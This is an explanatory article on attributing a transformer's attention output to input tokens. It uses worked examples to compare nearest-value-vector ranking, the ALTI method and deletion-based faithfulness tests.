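# Finding the Most Influential Input Token by Comparing Value Vectors with the Attention Output

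## How an attention layer builds its output, and what "influence" can mean

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. Their attention layers pass information from one word of a text to another, while their other parts process each position separately. Attention is therefore a good place to start when looking for the words that led a model to its prediction. Each attention layer gives every word an attention weight between 0 and 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that these weights are only one of two factors in the layer's output. The layer multiplies each weight by a vector, so a word with a large weight adds almost nothing if its vector is tiny. Many researchers have read the weights alone as a ranking of importance, which leaves out the size of the vectors.

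The simplest vector-based way to find the most influential input token is to compare each token's value vector with the attention layer's output and pick the closest. Whether closeness indicates influence depends on how the layer computes its output and on what we mean by influence.

### The steps of the computation

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) presented the original transformer, which used vectors of 512 numbers. The model holds one vector for each position in the text, and each layer in turn revises these vectors.

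To compute its output at one position, the attention layer multiplies the vector at that position by a learned matrix (a table of numbers fixed by training) to produce a query. It also multiplies every token's vector by two other learned matrices, which gives each token a key and a value. The layer uses the query and the keys only to set the weights. For each token, it computes the dot product of the query and that token's key by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It then divides this score by the square root of the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that very large scores would hamper training.

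The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose four tokens have the scores 2.48, 1.61, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials are about 12, 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 20, so the weights are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1. In a model that generates text from left to right, the layer first sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so those tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

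Only now do the values come in. The layer multiplies each token's value vector v by the token's weight α and adds up the products:

o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

The sum o is the attention output, and each product t = αv is a weighted value vector.

Real layers run this procedure several times side by side. Each run, or head, has its own query, key and value matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with value vectors of 64 entries each. Their layer laid the eight results end to end and multiplied the whole row by one more learned matrix, the output matrix. Put that way, it is hard to see what any single token supplied. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut the output matrix into one block per head. Multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives the same vector as before. And since multiplying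 a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying every term and then adding, one can apply each block to the value vectors one at a time. Writing Oₕ for the block of head h, token j supplies

tⱼ = Σₕ αⱼₕ vⱼₕ Oₕ

and the output of the layer is o = Σⱼ tⱼ. So the output of an attention layer is exactly a sum with one vector per input token. Nothing in the derivation is an approximation. (Some models also add a constant vector, a bias, which belongs to no token in particular.) Every method that compares tokens' vectors with the output rests on this fact.

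Elhage and colleagues stress that a head separately determines how much to take from each token, using the queries and keys, and what to take, using the values and the output matrix. Once the weights are fixed, each token's vector contributes to the output independently of the other tokens. But the weights themselves depend on all the tokens, because softmax divides by a total over all of them. The weighted sum therefore fully describes how the layer put together this one output, but it doesn't show what the layer would have produced from a different text.

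### The residual connection and layer normalisation

The attention block consists of the attention layer, a residual connection and layer normalisation. The residual connection adds the position's old vector to the attention output, so the layer modifies the vector rather than replacing it. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number and adds another learned number.

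*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the output after the residual connection and layer normalization is still a sum of one vector per token, plus a learned constant. The residual connection adds the old vector only to the term for the position's own token. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so normalization can subtract each term's mean separately. The standard deviation depends on all the tokens at once, but after it has been computed it is a single number that divides every term.

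Including these operations greatly reduces the measured contribution of other positions. In the same 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions in BERT-base, a model trained to fill in masked words. The average share was 97.1 per cent when measured by attention weights and 85.2 per cent when measured by vector lengths. It fell to 22.3 per cent when they also counted the residual connection, and to 18.8 per cent when they added layer normalisation. Since most of the new vector then comes from the position's old vector, a ranking of tokens over the whole attention block will tend to favour the position's own token, whereas a ranking over the attention layer alone may not.

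Newer models normalise before each block rather than after it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Some, such as Llama 2, use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean. Normalising first makes the weighted sum easier to work with, because it acts on each token's vector before the layer forms the values, and the attention output enters the residual sum unchanged.

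### A small example

Every method is illustrated with the following four tokens. The example has one head, two-entry vectors, and no output matrix, residual connection or normalisation. Normalisation is left out because, with only two entries, it would turn almost any vector into (1, −1) or (−1, 1) before applying its learned scale and shift.

| Token | Attention weight α | Value vector v | Weighted value vector t = αv |
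|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.30, 0) |
| B | 0.25 | (4, 2) | (1.00, 0.50) |
| C | 0.10 | (2.5, −5) | (0.25, −0.50) |
| D | 0.05 | (1, 0) | (0.05, 0) |
| Attention output o | | | (1, 0) |

The weights come from the softmax calculation above. Adding the last column gives −0.30 + 1.00 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1 in the first coordinate and 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 in the second.

*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) lists what determines such a sum: the weight on each vector, the vector's length, and its direction relative to the others. All three matter in this example. Token A has more than half of the attention, but its value vector is short and points away from the output. C has a tenth of the attention and the longest value vector of the four. The contributions of B and C have opposite signs in the second coordinate and cancel completely there. The arithmetic is the same in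 real layers, which have far more tokens and hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### Four questions in one

The question of which of the four tokens was most influential is not yet precise enough to answer, because "most influential" can mean at least four things.

The most influential token can mean the one whose value vector most resembles the attention output. This comparison ignores how the layer computed the output. A value vector can therefore be close to the output even if the layer gave it very little weight.

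The most influential token can also mean the one that supplied most of the output. The output is a sum of contributions from the tokens, so finding this token requires dividing the output among them. But these contributions are vectors, and vectors can cancel. If one token adds something that another takes away, the total is the same as if neither had been there. Any rule for dividing up the output has to decide how much credit to give each token in such a pair, and reasonable rules differ.

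The most influential token can be defined as the one whose removal would change the output most. Testing this means comparing the output with what the layer would produce from a different input, one without the token. The remaining attention weights would be larger in that case, because they must still sum to 1. A token therefore affects the output through both the vector it adds and the attention it takes from other tokens, but the weighted sum shows only the vector.

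People who build or audit models usually care more about which token most affects the model's prediction. Later parts of the model need not respond equally to every direction in the attention output. If the prediction in the small example depended only on the second coordinate, A and D would contribute nothing to it, while B and C would contribute equal and opposite amounts. In a deep model, the vector at a position after the first layer is already a mixture of several tokens, so a position's score is not quite a score for the word that stood there. There are also several ways to measure a token's effect on the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 primer describes how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in a token's vector, how far removing the token lowers the probability, and how much a vector adds directly to the model's raw score for a word.

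The methods below measure different kinds of influence. Comparing raw value vectors with the output measures resemblance. Vector lengths and projections are meant to measure supply, token removal measures how the output changes without a token, and gradients measure sensitivity to small changes. Proximity methods are open to dispute when they treat resemblance as a measure of supply. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) proposes ALTI, a method based on the expectation that the closer a token's transformed vector lies to the output, the more the token contributed. That expectation needs justification because the output is a sum whose terms can overshoot it and cancel each other.

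### Attribution, faithfulness and two deletion tests

Attribution means assigning each input token a score for its part in a model's prediction. The direct way to do this is to delete tokens and measure how the prediction changes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes this method as common but computationally demanding, since the model has to run again for each deletion. Scores based on weights or vectors inside the model are attractive largely because they need only a single run. However, they have to be shown to reflect a token's effect on the prediction, which deletion measures directly.

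An explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation convinces the judge but doesn't match the model's computation, it may be worse than none. They conclude that human opinions of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness. They also think one shouldn't expect a clean pass or fail, because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong on some inputs. They want to know how faithful a method is, and on which models, tasks and inputs.

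Most experiments on these methods use two tests defined in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). Both tests start from the attribution's ranking of the tokens and p, the probability the model gives to its predicted class, whether or not that class is correct.

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the top-ranked tokens)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(top-ranked tokens alone)

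A classifier might give a restaurant review a 0.95 probability of being negative. Without the tokens that an attribution ranks highest, the probability drops to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those tokens, it is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because the model should lose confidence without the tokens that mattered. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low. Either number can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the supposedly important tokens were removed.

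A single cut-off would be arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues average their scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. They also report scores for random rankings, a baseline needed to interpret the results. On film reviews, ranking tokens by attention weight gave a comprehensiveness of 0.129 and a sufficiency of 0.097, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. On reports of medical trials, where their classifier performed poorly, comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for random rankings. Cunningham and Cirone adapt the tests to models that generate text. They set the value vectors of the chosen tokens to zero in every layer, without changing the text, and record the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.

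These tests measure how removing tokens affects the prediction, so a score could measure resemblance perfectly and still fail both. The tests also assume that tokens contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption and decline to endorse. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", deleting either one may not change the prediction, although the model used both. A text with half its words missing is also unlike ordinary text, and Ferrando and colleagues warn in the primer that models can behave oddly on such inputs.

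The tests also don't always agree. A related measure counts what fraction of the top-ranked tokens one must delete before the predicted class flips. Explanations that do best on this measure can have the worst sufficiency, according to work cited in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

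## The simplest version: which value vector lies nearest the output

The simplest version of the method takes each token's value vector, before the layer multiplies it by its attention weight, and measures how close it is to the attention output. It treats the token with the closest vector as the most influential.

There are several ways to measure closeness. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences. These two measures can rank vectors differently. A vector that differs from the output by 3 in one entry is farther away by Euclidean distance than one that differs by 2 in each of two entries (3 against 2.83), but nearer by Manhattan distance (3 against 4). Cosine similarity compares only directions. It is the dot product divided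 by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it ranges from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions.

In the running example, the output is (1, 0), and the comparison gives these results:

| Token | Attention weight | Euclidean distance from v to o | Manhattan distance from v to o | Cosine similarity of v and o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.5 | −1.00 |
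| B | 0.25 | 3.61 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.10 | 5.22 | 6.5 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

All three measures rank D first, although D received the least attention. A comes second by distance because its value vector is short, but last by cosine because that vector points directly away from the output.

### When one token takes nearly all the attention

The method is tempting because of an extreme case. If one token had all the attention, the output would be an exact copy of its value vector. With slightly less than all the attention, the output should still be nearly a copy, and a short proof shows how nearly. Since the weights sum to 1, the gap between the output and the value of any token k is

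o − vₖ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ − vₖ = Σⱼ αⱼ(vⱼ − vₖ)

The term for k itself is zero, and the weights of the other tokens sum to 1 − αₖ. A sum of vectors is never longer than the lengths of its terms added together. If Rₖ is the largest distance between vₖ and any other value vector, then

||o − vₖ|| ≤ (1 − αₖ) Rₖ

The same argument works for Manhattan distance. If a token has 95 per cent of the attention, its value vector is at most 0.05Rₖ from the output. *Sessa* (2026), a paper on a new attention-based architecture, proves a looser bound that replaces Rₖ with twice the length of the longest value vector. For token A, the actual distance is 1.5, the bound above gives 2.33, and the looser bound gives 4.47.

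Being near the output doesn't make a vector the nearest, since another value vector could be nearer still. Let rₖ be the distance from vₖ to the closest other value vector. If the output lies within half of rₖ from vₖ, every other value vector must be farther away. The bound guarantees this whenever

αₖ > 1 − rₖ / (2Rₖ)

If all the other value vectors are equally far from vₖ, any weight above one half is enough. If the farthest is five times as far away as the closest, the weight has to exceed 0.9. For A, the threshold is 0.87, because D's value vector is close to A's and C's is far away. A's actual weight of 0.60 is below that. Raising it to 0.90 and shrinking the other three weights in proportion would move the output to (−0.125, 0), which is 0.375 from A's value vector and 1.125 from D's, so the method would rank A first.

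Softmax can produce such weights, but only if the top score is well ahead. *Sessa* also shows that a weight of at least 1 − δ is guaranteed once the top score leads every other by the logarithm of (n − 1)/δ, where n is the number of tokens. For a weight of 0.9, a lead of 3.4 is enough among four tokens, but a thousand tokens may require 9.2. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) similarly shows that the gap between softmax attention and picking only the top token shrinks exponentially as the top score's lead grows.

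Long texts make this harder. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* that if the scores stay within a fixed range, individual softmax weights shrink roughly in proportion to 1/L as the text length L grows. A head can still concentrate its attention in a long text, but only by producing larger gaps between scores.

### Matching the output by coincidence

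The bound implies that a token with nearly all the attention has a value vector near the output, but a token with little attention can have one too. D's value vector equals the output, yet D's weighted value vector is (0.05, 0), which is 5 per cent of the output.

An exact formula shows how this happens. *MomentKV* (2026), which is about saving memory by discarding stored keys and values, splits the tokens into two groups and writes the output as a weighted average of the groups' own averages. Put token k in one group and all the others in the other. If mₖ is the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, then o = αₖvₖ + (1 − αₖ)mₖ, and so

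||o − vₖ|| = (1 − αₖ) ||mₖ − vₖ||

The distance is small if the token has a large weight or if its value vector lies close to the average of the others. For A, the formula gives 0.40 × 3.75 = 1.5. For D, the average of the other three is (0.95, 0) / 0.95 = (1, 0), which equals D's own value vector. The distance is therefore zero whatever D's weight, and removing D would leave the output unchanged.

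A token with no attention weight could match the output just as well. In a model that generates text from left to right, later tokens have no weight, but one with the value vector (1, 0) would tie with D for first place. The comparison would normally leave out later tokens, but an earlier token with a weight of one in a million can cause the same problem.

### Why the nearest token is the most typical one

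A value vector can match the output by coincidence because the output is a weighted average of all the value vectors. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) points out that a head's output can never leave the region its value vectors enclose. The output usually lies inside that region rather than on its edge, and the value vectors closest to it are those in the middle.

For Euclidean distance this can be made exact. Take any token k and average the squared distances from vₖ to all the value vectors, using the attention weights:

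Σⱼ αⱼ||vⱼ − vₖ||² = Σⱼ αⱼ||vⱼ − o||² + ||o − vₖ||²

(This follows from writing vⱼ − vₖ as (vⱼ − o) + (o − vₖ) and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because the weighted average of vⱼ − o is zero.) The first term on the right is the same for every k, so the token nearest the output is the one whose value vector has the smallest attention-weighted average squared distance to all the value vectors. In other words, it is the most typical of the tokens the head attended to. In the example, this average is 7.325 for D and 9.575 for A, and the difference is 1.5², A's squared distance from the output.

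If one token gets nearly all the attention, its value vector dominates the average and is therefore nearest the output. When attention is spread out, which value vector is nearest depends mainly on how the vectors happen to lie. Even a head that attends equally to every token has a value vector nearest the output.

The method works even with spread-out attention in one case, when all value vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. The squared distance from vₖ to the output is then 1 + ||o||² − 2αₖ, so ranking tokens from nearest to farthest is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest attention weight, which doesn't require measuring any distances.

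In real models, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar value vectors. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2026) modelled the cosine similarity between two tokens' value vectors as falling exponentially with the distance between their positions, with an average error of about 9 per cent. A token whose value vector is similar to many others therefore has an advantage that doesn't come from its own attention weight.

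### Near-identical value vectors

The method cannot distinguish two tokens with the same value vector, even if one has fifty times the attention weight of the other. This is common in the first layer of a language model, because many current models add word-order information only to the queries and keys, so every occurrence of a word has the same value vector in that layer. In later layers, context makes these vectors differ, but small differences can decide the ranking for reasons that have little to do with influence.

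Duplicates also affect the other tokens' ranks. Suppose token X has the value vector (1, 0) and a weight of 0.4, while two other tokens share the value vector (0, 1) and have weights of 0.3 each. The output is (0.4, 0.6), which is 0.85 from X's value vector and 0.57 from the shared one, so X ranks last even though it has the largest weight. This ranking is arguably reasonable, because the duplicates together contributed more than X did. If so, it makes sense to treat them as one candidate with a weight of 0.6, since the method can't distinguish between them.

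### Vectors of different lengths

The token whose value vector lies nearest the output may not contribute the most to it, even when attention is highly concentrated on that token, because its value vector may be very short. Suppose one token has 90 per cent of the attention and a value vector of zero, and another has 10 per cent and a value vector of length 1. The output has length 0.1. It lies 0.1 from the first token's value vector and 0.9 from the second's, so the method ranks the first token higher, although the whole output came from the second.

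Something close to this happens in real models because of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) describes two typical sinks, the first token and often the first full stop or line break, and finds that their value vectors are strikingly small for the attention they get. Mudarisov and colleagues (2026) found the same for the first token, and found that the lengths of the remaining tokens' value vectors typically vary by only 2 or 3 per cent within a head. It is therefore fair to assume comparable lengths within one head once the sinks are set aside.

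Cosine similarity ignores length, which causes the opposite problem. D scores 1 and B scores 0.89, although B's value vector is more than four times as long and has five times the attention weight. A value vector a thousandth as long as D's would also score 1 if it pointed the same way. Ranking by cosine alone uses only one of the three factors that Cunningham and Cirone list, direction, and ignores attention weight and length.

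Cosine similarity also depends on any component the value vectors share. If every value vector contains the same vector c, the output contains c in full because the attention weights sum to 1. When c is large, every value vector points in roughly the same direction as the output. For example, if c has length 3 and each token adds its own vector of length 1, with these added vectors perpendicular to c and to each other, a token with almost no attention can still have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Distance avoids this problem because subtracting the output from a value vector cancels c.

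In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the attention output at each position and that position's own value vector, using a 1.3-billion-parameter language model and 1,024 text sequences. The similarity was high on average and tended to rise in later layers. Zhai attributes this partly to positions attending to themselves and partly to the positive correlation between value vectors in a sequence. Only the first of these reflects how much the token contributed to the output.

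Zhai then trained models whose attention layers remove the part of the output that lies along the position's own value vector. Average accuracy on eight tasks rose by 0.26 percentage points for a model with 0.7 billion parameters and by 1.36 for one with 2.7 billion. So a transformer can work without the component that makes the output similar to that value vector. But these models were trained without it from the start, so an ordinary model may still use it.

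### Heads and the output matrix

In a real layer, a value vector usually has far fewer entries than the layer's output, so the distance between them isn't defined. One can instead compare the value vector with its own head's result, either before the output matrix is applied or after multiplying both by that head's block of the matrix. If the two vectors are equal, they stay equal after the multiplication. Other distances change, because the matrix stretches some directions more than others, so the nearest token before the multiplication may not be the nearest after it.

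Each head can also have its own nearest token. Adding up a token's unweighted vectors over all heads doesn't give a sound score for the layer, because the layer's output is generally not an average of these sums, even though each head's output is an average of its value vectors. The bound would guarantee a close match only for a token that received nearly all the attention in every head.

The nearest value vector is therefore reasonable evidence of which token supplied most of the output if:

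- one token takes nearly all of the head's attention;
- its value vector is clearly different from every other token's;
- the value vectors have comparable lengths;
- the comparison covers one head at a time;
- the value vectors and the output are both taken before the output matrix, or both after it.

### Related measures in published work

No published method appears to measure influence with this unweighted comparison, though several are similar. ALTI, by Ferrando and colleagues, applies the attention weights to the vectors before comparing them with the output.

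*VisiPruner* (2025), a method for discarding image tokens in models that process both images and text, measures a token's influence by blocking attention to it and recomputing the attention output. It compares the new output with the original using cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. Low similarity indicates an influential token, whereas in the nearest-value method high similarity does.

The comparison most similar in form is in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), which uses learned weights to combine the internal vectors of a prompt's tokens into one vector. For a set of example prompts, it shows the cosine similarity between the combined vector and each token's original vector, next to the token's weight. The combined vector isn't an attention output, and the paper presents the similarities as a complement to the weights. Some template tokens, the fixed markers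 that chat software places around a user's message, have high similarities.

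## Measuring distance after the attention weight is applied: the ALTI method

Comparing raw value vectors with the output goes wrong mainly because it leaves out the attention weights, which is why token D ranked first in the running example. The obvious fix is to multiply each value vector by its weight before measuring the distance.

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which Ferrando and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies the attention weight before measuring distance and extends the comparison from one head to the whole attention block. It splits the block's output into one vector per token, measures how far each vector lies from the output, and turns the distances into shares that sum to 1.

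### One vector per token

ALTI starts from Kobayashi and colleagues' exact decomposition of the attention block. For a model such as BERT, which normalises after the attention layer, let y be the block's output at position i. Token j's part of y begins as tⱼ, its weighted value vector summed over heads. The residual connection adds xᵢ, the block's input at position i, to token i's part.

Layer normalisation comes last. Most of it is linear, so one matrix L can do the work. L is the product of two simpler matrices. One has (n − 1)/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else, where n is the number of entries in the vector. Multiplying a vector by this matrix subtracts the mean of its entries. The other matrix has the learned scaling numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. What remains is the division by the standard deviation σ of the summed vector. ALTI takes the value of σ from the model's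 actual run and treats it as a fixed number. The transformed vectors are then

Tⱼ = L tⱼ / σ for every other token

Tᵢ = L (tᵢ + xᵢ) / σ for the position's own token

and y is the sum of these vectors plus some constants that belong to no token.

### From distance to share

ALTI measures the Manhattan distance from each transformed vector to the block's output:

dⱼ = ||y − Tⱼ||₁

where the subscript 1 means that lengths are sums of absolute values. The proximity score is the output's length minus this distance, or zero if the result is negative:

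sⱼ = max(0, ||y||₁ − dⱼ)

ALTI divides each score by the total over all tokens to get each token's share. Repeating this at every position gives a square table of token-to-token shares for the layer. ALTI then multiplies the tables of successive layers to trace influence back to the input.

Ferrando and colleagues describe the cutoff only as neglecting vectors that lie farther from the output than the output's own length, but it can also be read as a comparison with the zero vector. A token that contributed nothing would have a transformed vector of zero, which lies ||y||₁ from the output. The score therefore measures how much closer the token's vector is to the output than the zero vector is. If the token's vector is farther away than the zero vector, the token scores 0.

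The score sⱼ also can't exceed the length of Tⱼ, because the triangle inequality implies that the output's length is at most the distance dⱼ plus the length of Tⱼ. This limit prevents the worst failures of the unweighted comparison. A token with one millionth of the attention can't score more than a millionth of its value vector's length, even if that vector equals the output. An attention sink with a value vector of zero scores zero no matter how much attention it gets. Two tokens with the same value vector now get different scores if their weights differ.

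### The running example

The example has no residual connection or normalisation, so each transformed vector is the weighted value vector t. The output (1, 0) has length 1 by either measure.

| Token | t | Manhattan distance | Score | Share | Euclidean distance | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.30, 0) | 1.30 | 0 | 0% | 1.30 | 0 | 0% |
| B | (1.00, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 91% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 77% |
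| C | (0.25, −0.50) | 1.25 | 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 15% |
| D | (0.05, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8% |

B comes first by a wide margin, which seems right because it supplied most of the output. D falls from first place to a small share. A has 60 per cent of the attention, but its share is zero because its vector points away from the output.

The order of C and D depends on the choice of distance. The Manhattan score can be calculated entry by entry. Where the output's entry is positive, a token's entry raises its score up to the output's value, and any excess or negative amount lowers it. (For negative output entries the signs are reversed.) Where the output's entry is zero, the token's entry lowers the score by its full size. C gains 0.25 from the first entry and loses 0.50 from the second, for a total of −0.25, which the cutoff raises to zero. Euclidean distance squares the differences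 before adding them, which penalises C less here and gives it a distance of 0.90.

Manhattan distance also depends on the coordinate axes, whereas Euclidean distance doesn't. Rotating all the vectors in the example by 45 degrees leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged, and the rotated vectors still add up to the rotated output. But C's Manhattan share rises from zero to 31 per cent, with 63 per cent for B and 6 per cent for D. In a real model the axes aren't entirely arbitrary, because layer normalisation rescales each entry separately, but a share that depends this much on the axes is hard to interpret as a measure of how much a token supplied.

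### Why direction, and why Manhattan distance

Kobayashi and colleagues measured each token's contribution by the Euclidean length of its transformed vector. Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for replacing length with distance.

One argument for using distance instead of length is that the transformed vectors point in varied directions. On 500 sentences from a sentiment dataset, they were much less aligned than the attention block's outputs, which tend to be nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity close to 1 between two chosen at random. In the early layers, the transformed vectors spread out almost evenly in all directions. If they were nearly parallel, their lengths would add up like ordinary numbers, and length alone would be a reasonable measure of contribution. Because they aren't, a long vector may add little to the output or even work against it. In the example, A's weighted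 vector is six times as long as D's but points the wrong way. This is a good argument for taking direction into account, but not for distance in particular, since measuring how far each vector reaches along the output's direction would also do that.

The other reason concerns the choice of Manhattan distance. Earlier studies had found that a few entries of a transformer's vectors have disproportionately large values and dominate measures of similarity. Euclidean distance makes this worse because it squares the difference in each entry. Suppose two vectors differ by 10 in one entry and by 0.5 in each of 99 others. The large difference makes up 80 per cent of the squared Euclidean distance but only 17 per cent of the Manhattan distance.

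Reducing the influence of these entries, as Manhattan distance does, removes a distortion if they are quirks of training that later layers hardly use, but it hides part of a token's real effect if later layers rely on them. We can't tell which is true from geometry alone. The main support for Manhattan distance is empirical, since it did better than Euclidean distance in nearly all of the deletion tests that Ferrando and colleagues ran.

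### Constants that belong to no token

Many models add learned constant vectors, or biases, at several points: one to each value vector, one after the output matrix, and one (usually written β) at the end of layer normalisation. Kobayashi and colleagues keep the value bias inside each token's vector, so each vector includes a copy of the bias multiplied by the token's attention weight. Since the weights in a head sum to 1, these copies add up to exactly one bias. The ALTI paper leaves the value bias out of its formulas for simplicity.

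The output bias and β don't belong to any token. Kobayashi and colleagues could set β aside because they compared only the lengths of the tokens' vectors. ALTI can't do this as easily because it measures the distance from each token's vector to the full output y, which includes both constants. It assigns shares only to the tokens, whose vectors don't add up to y.

This can change the ranking. Suppose the layer in the running example also added the constant (0, −1), making the output (1, −1). The tokens' vectors stay the same, but the constant gives the output's second entry the same sign as C's and the opposite sign to B's. The Manhattan scores become 0.75 for C, 0.50 for B and 0.05 for D, so C moves into first place with 58 per cent and B drops to 38 per cent.

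*DecompX* (2023), a later decomposition method, divides β among the tokens instead of leaving it as a remainder. A simpler fix for ALTI would be to subtract the constants from y before measuring the distances, so that the tokens' vectors add up exactly to the target.

β also determines whether the scale σ matters to the shares. In a BERT-style block, σ divides every transformed vector and the output bias by the same number. If β were zero, halving σ would double all the vectors, the output and the scores, and leave every share unchanged.

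### When normalisation comes before attention

Most newer language models normalise each token's vector before the attention layer uses it. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) derived the decomposition for this arrangement in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. The main difference is that the model divides each token's vector by its own standard deviation before forming the value, instead of dividing the whole sum by one σ. These standard deviations differ from token to token, so they no longer cancel out of the shares.

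The constants are also placed differently. β is now added before the value matrix, so the value and output matrices transform it along with the token's own content. Each token's term includes β and the value bias in proportion to its attention weight, and only the output bias remains separate. Part of each token's vector therefore depends only on its attention weights, and this part is the same for any two tokens with equal weights in every head, whatever words they are.

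Llama models' normalisation doesn't subtract the mean, so the mean-subtracting matrix drops out of L and the rest of the derivation stays the same. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) adapted a successor of ALTI to these models. They also had to handle heads that share their keys and values.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, apply the same score to any sum of vectors, including the sum of a feed-forward layer's output and its residual connection. For attention, they score each head's part of a token separately, with the residual connection as its own term, and then add up the scores for each token. The 2022 version of ALTI adds up the heads' vectors first and scores the total. The two orders can give very different results. Suppose the output is (1, 0) and one token contributes (0.5,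 0.4) through one head and (0.5, −0.4) through another. The total equals the output, so it scores 1, the highest possible score, while the separate parts score only 0.1 each. Now suppose two heads each contribute (1, 0) from the same token and other tokens cancel the excess. The separate parts score 1 each, but their total, (2, 0), scores 0.

Scoring heads separately makes sense for finding which heads matter, as Ferrando and Voita wanted to do. For ranking tokens, adding up the vectors first seems better, because the layer passes on only the total.

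### What the score rewards

The Manhattan score is exactly right when there are no leftover constants and no two tokens push any entry of the output in opposite directions. Every entry a token supplies then lies between zero and the output's corresponding entry, so all of it adds to the token's score. Each token's score equals the Manhattan length of its vector, and the scores add up to the Manhattan length of the output, so each share is a true fraction of that length. For example, if one token supplies (2, 0) and another supplies (0, 1), their shares are 67 and 33 per cent. Euclidean distance lacks this property and gives 84 and 16 per cent. This is arguably a better reason to prefer Manhattan distance than either of the two in the paper.

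When token vectors cancel one another, the score no longer measures how much of the output each token supplied. Suppose a token's vector is a multiple of the output, t = ao. Its distance from the output is |1 − a| times the output's length, so its score is zero for negative a, rises in proportion to a from 0 to 1, then falls to zero at a = 2 and stays there. A token that supplied half the output therefore gets the same score as one that supplied one and a half times the output. A token that supplied three times the output scores zero, even though removing it without changing the other attention weights would reverse the direction of the layer's output.

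A token's vector can overshoot the output only if the other tokens' vectors cancel the excess. In BERT's full attention block, tokens at other positions rarely overshoot, because the position's old vector dominates the sum and their vectors are short relative to the output. Overshooting is a greater risk when the score is applied to the attention output alone. Cunningham and Cirone found that in several newer language models, the first token's value vector tends to point against the other tokens' vectors, so cancellation within an attention layer is normal in these models.

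Tokens can also score zero because of their direction. With Euclidean distance, a token scores above zero only if its vector is closer to the output than zero is, that is, if ||o − t||² < ||o||². Expanding the left side gives ||o||² − 2o·t + ||t||², so the condition is

o·t > ||t||² / 2

The right side is positive for any nonzero vector, so vectors at a right angle to the output or pointing against it score zero. At smaller angles, the condition limits how long the vector can be. A vector at 60 degrees to the output must be shorter than the output to score above zero. Its score peaks when it is half as long as the output, and even then the score is only 13 per cent of the output's length.

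When a token's vector is short, its Euclidean score is nearly the same as its projection onto the output's direction. The two differ noticeably only when the vector is long enough for its perpendicular component or its overshoot past the output to matter. In a block dominated by the residual connection, the Euclidean version of ALTI therefore behaves much like a projection with negative values set to zero.

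The Manhattan version is less strict about direction. If the output is (2, 1), the vector (−0.5, 0.75) points slightly against it, with a dot product of −0.25. But the vector still scores 0.25, because it loses 0.50 in the first entry and gains 0.75 in the second. For short vectors, the score depends on whether the token's entries have the same signs as the output's, and a small output entry counts as much as a large one. This is a drawback of reducing the influence of outsized entries.

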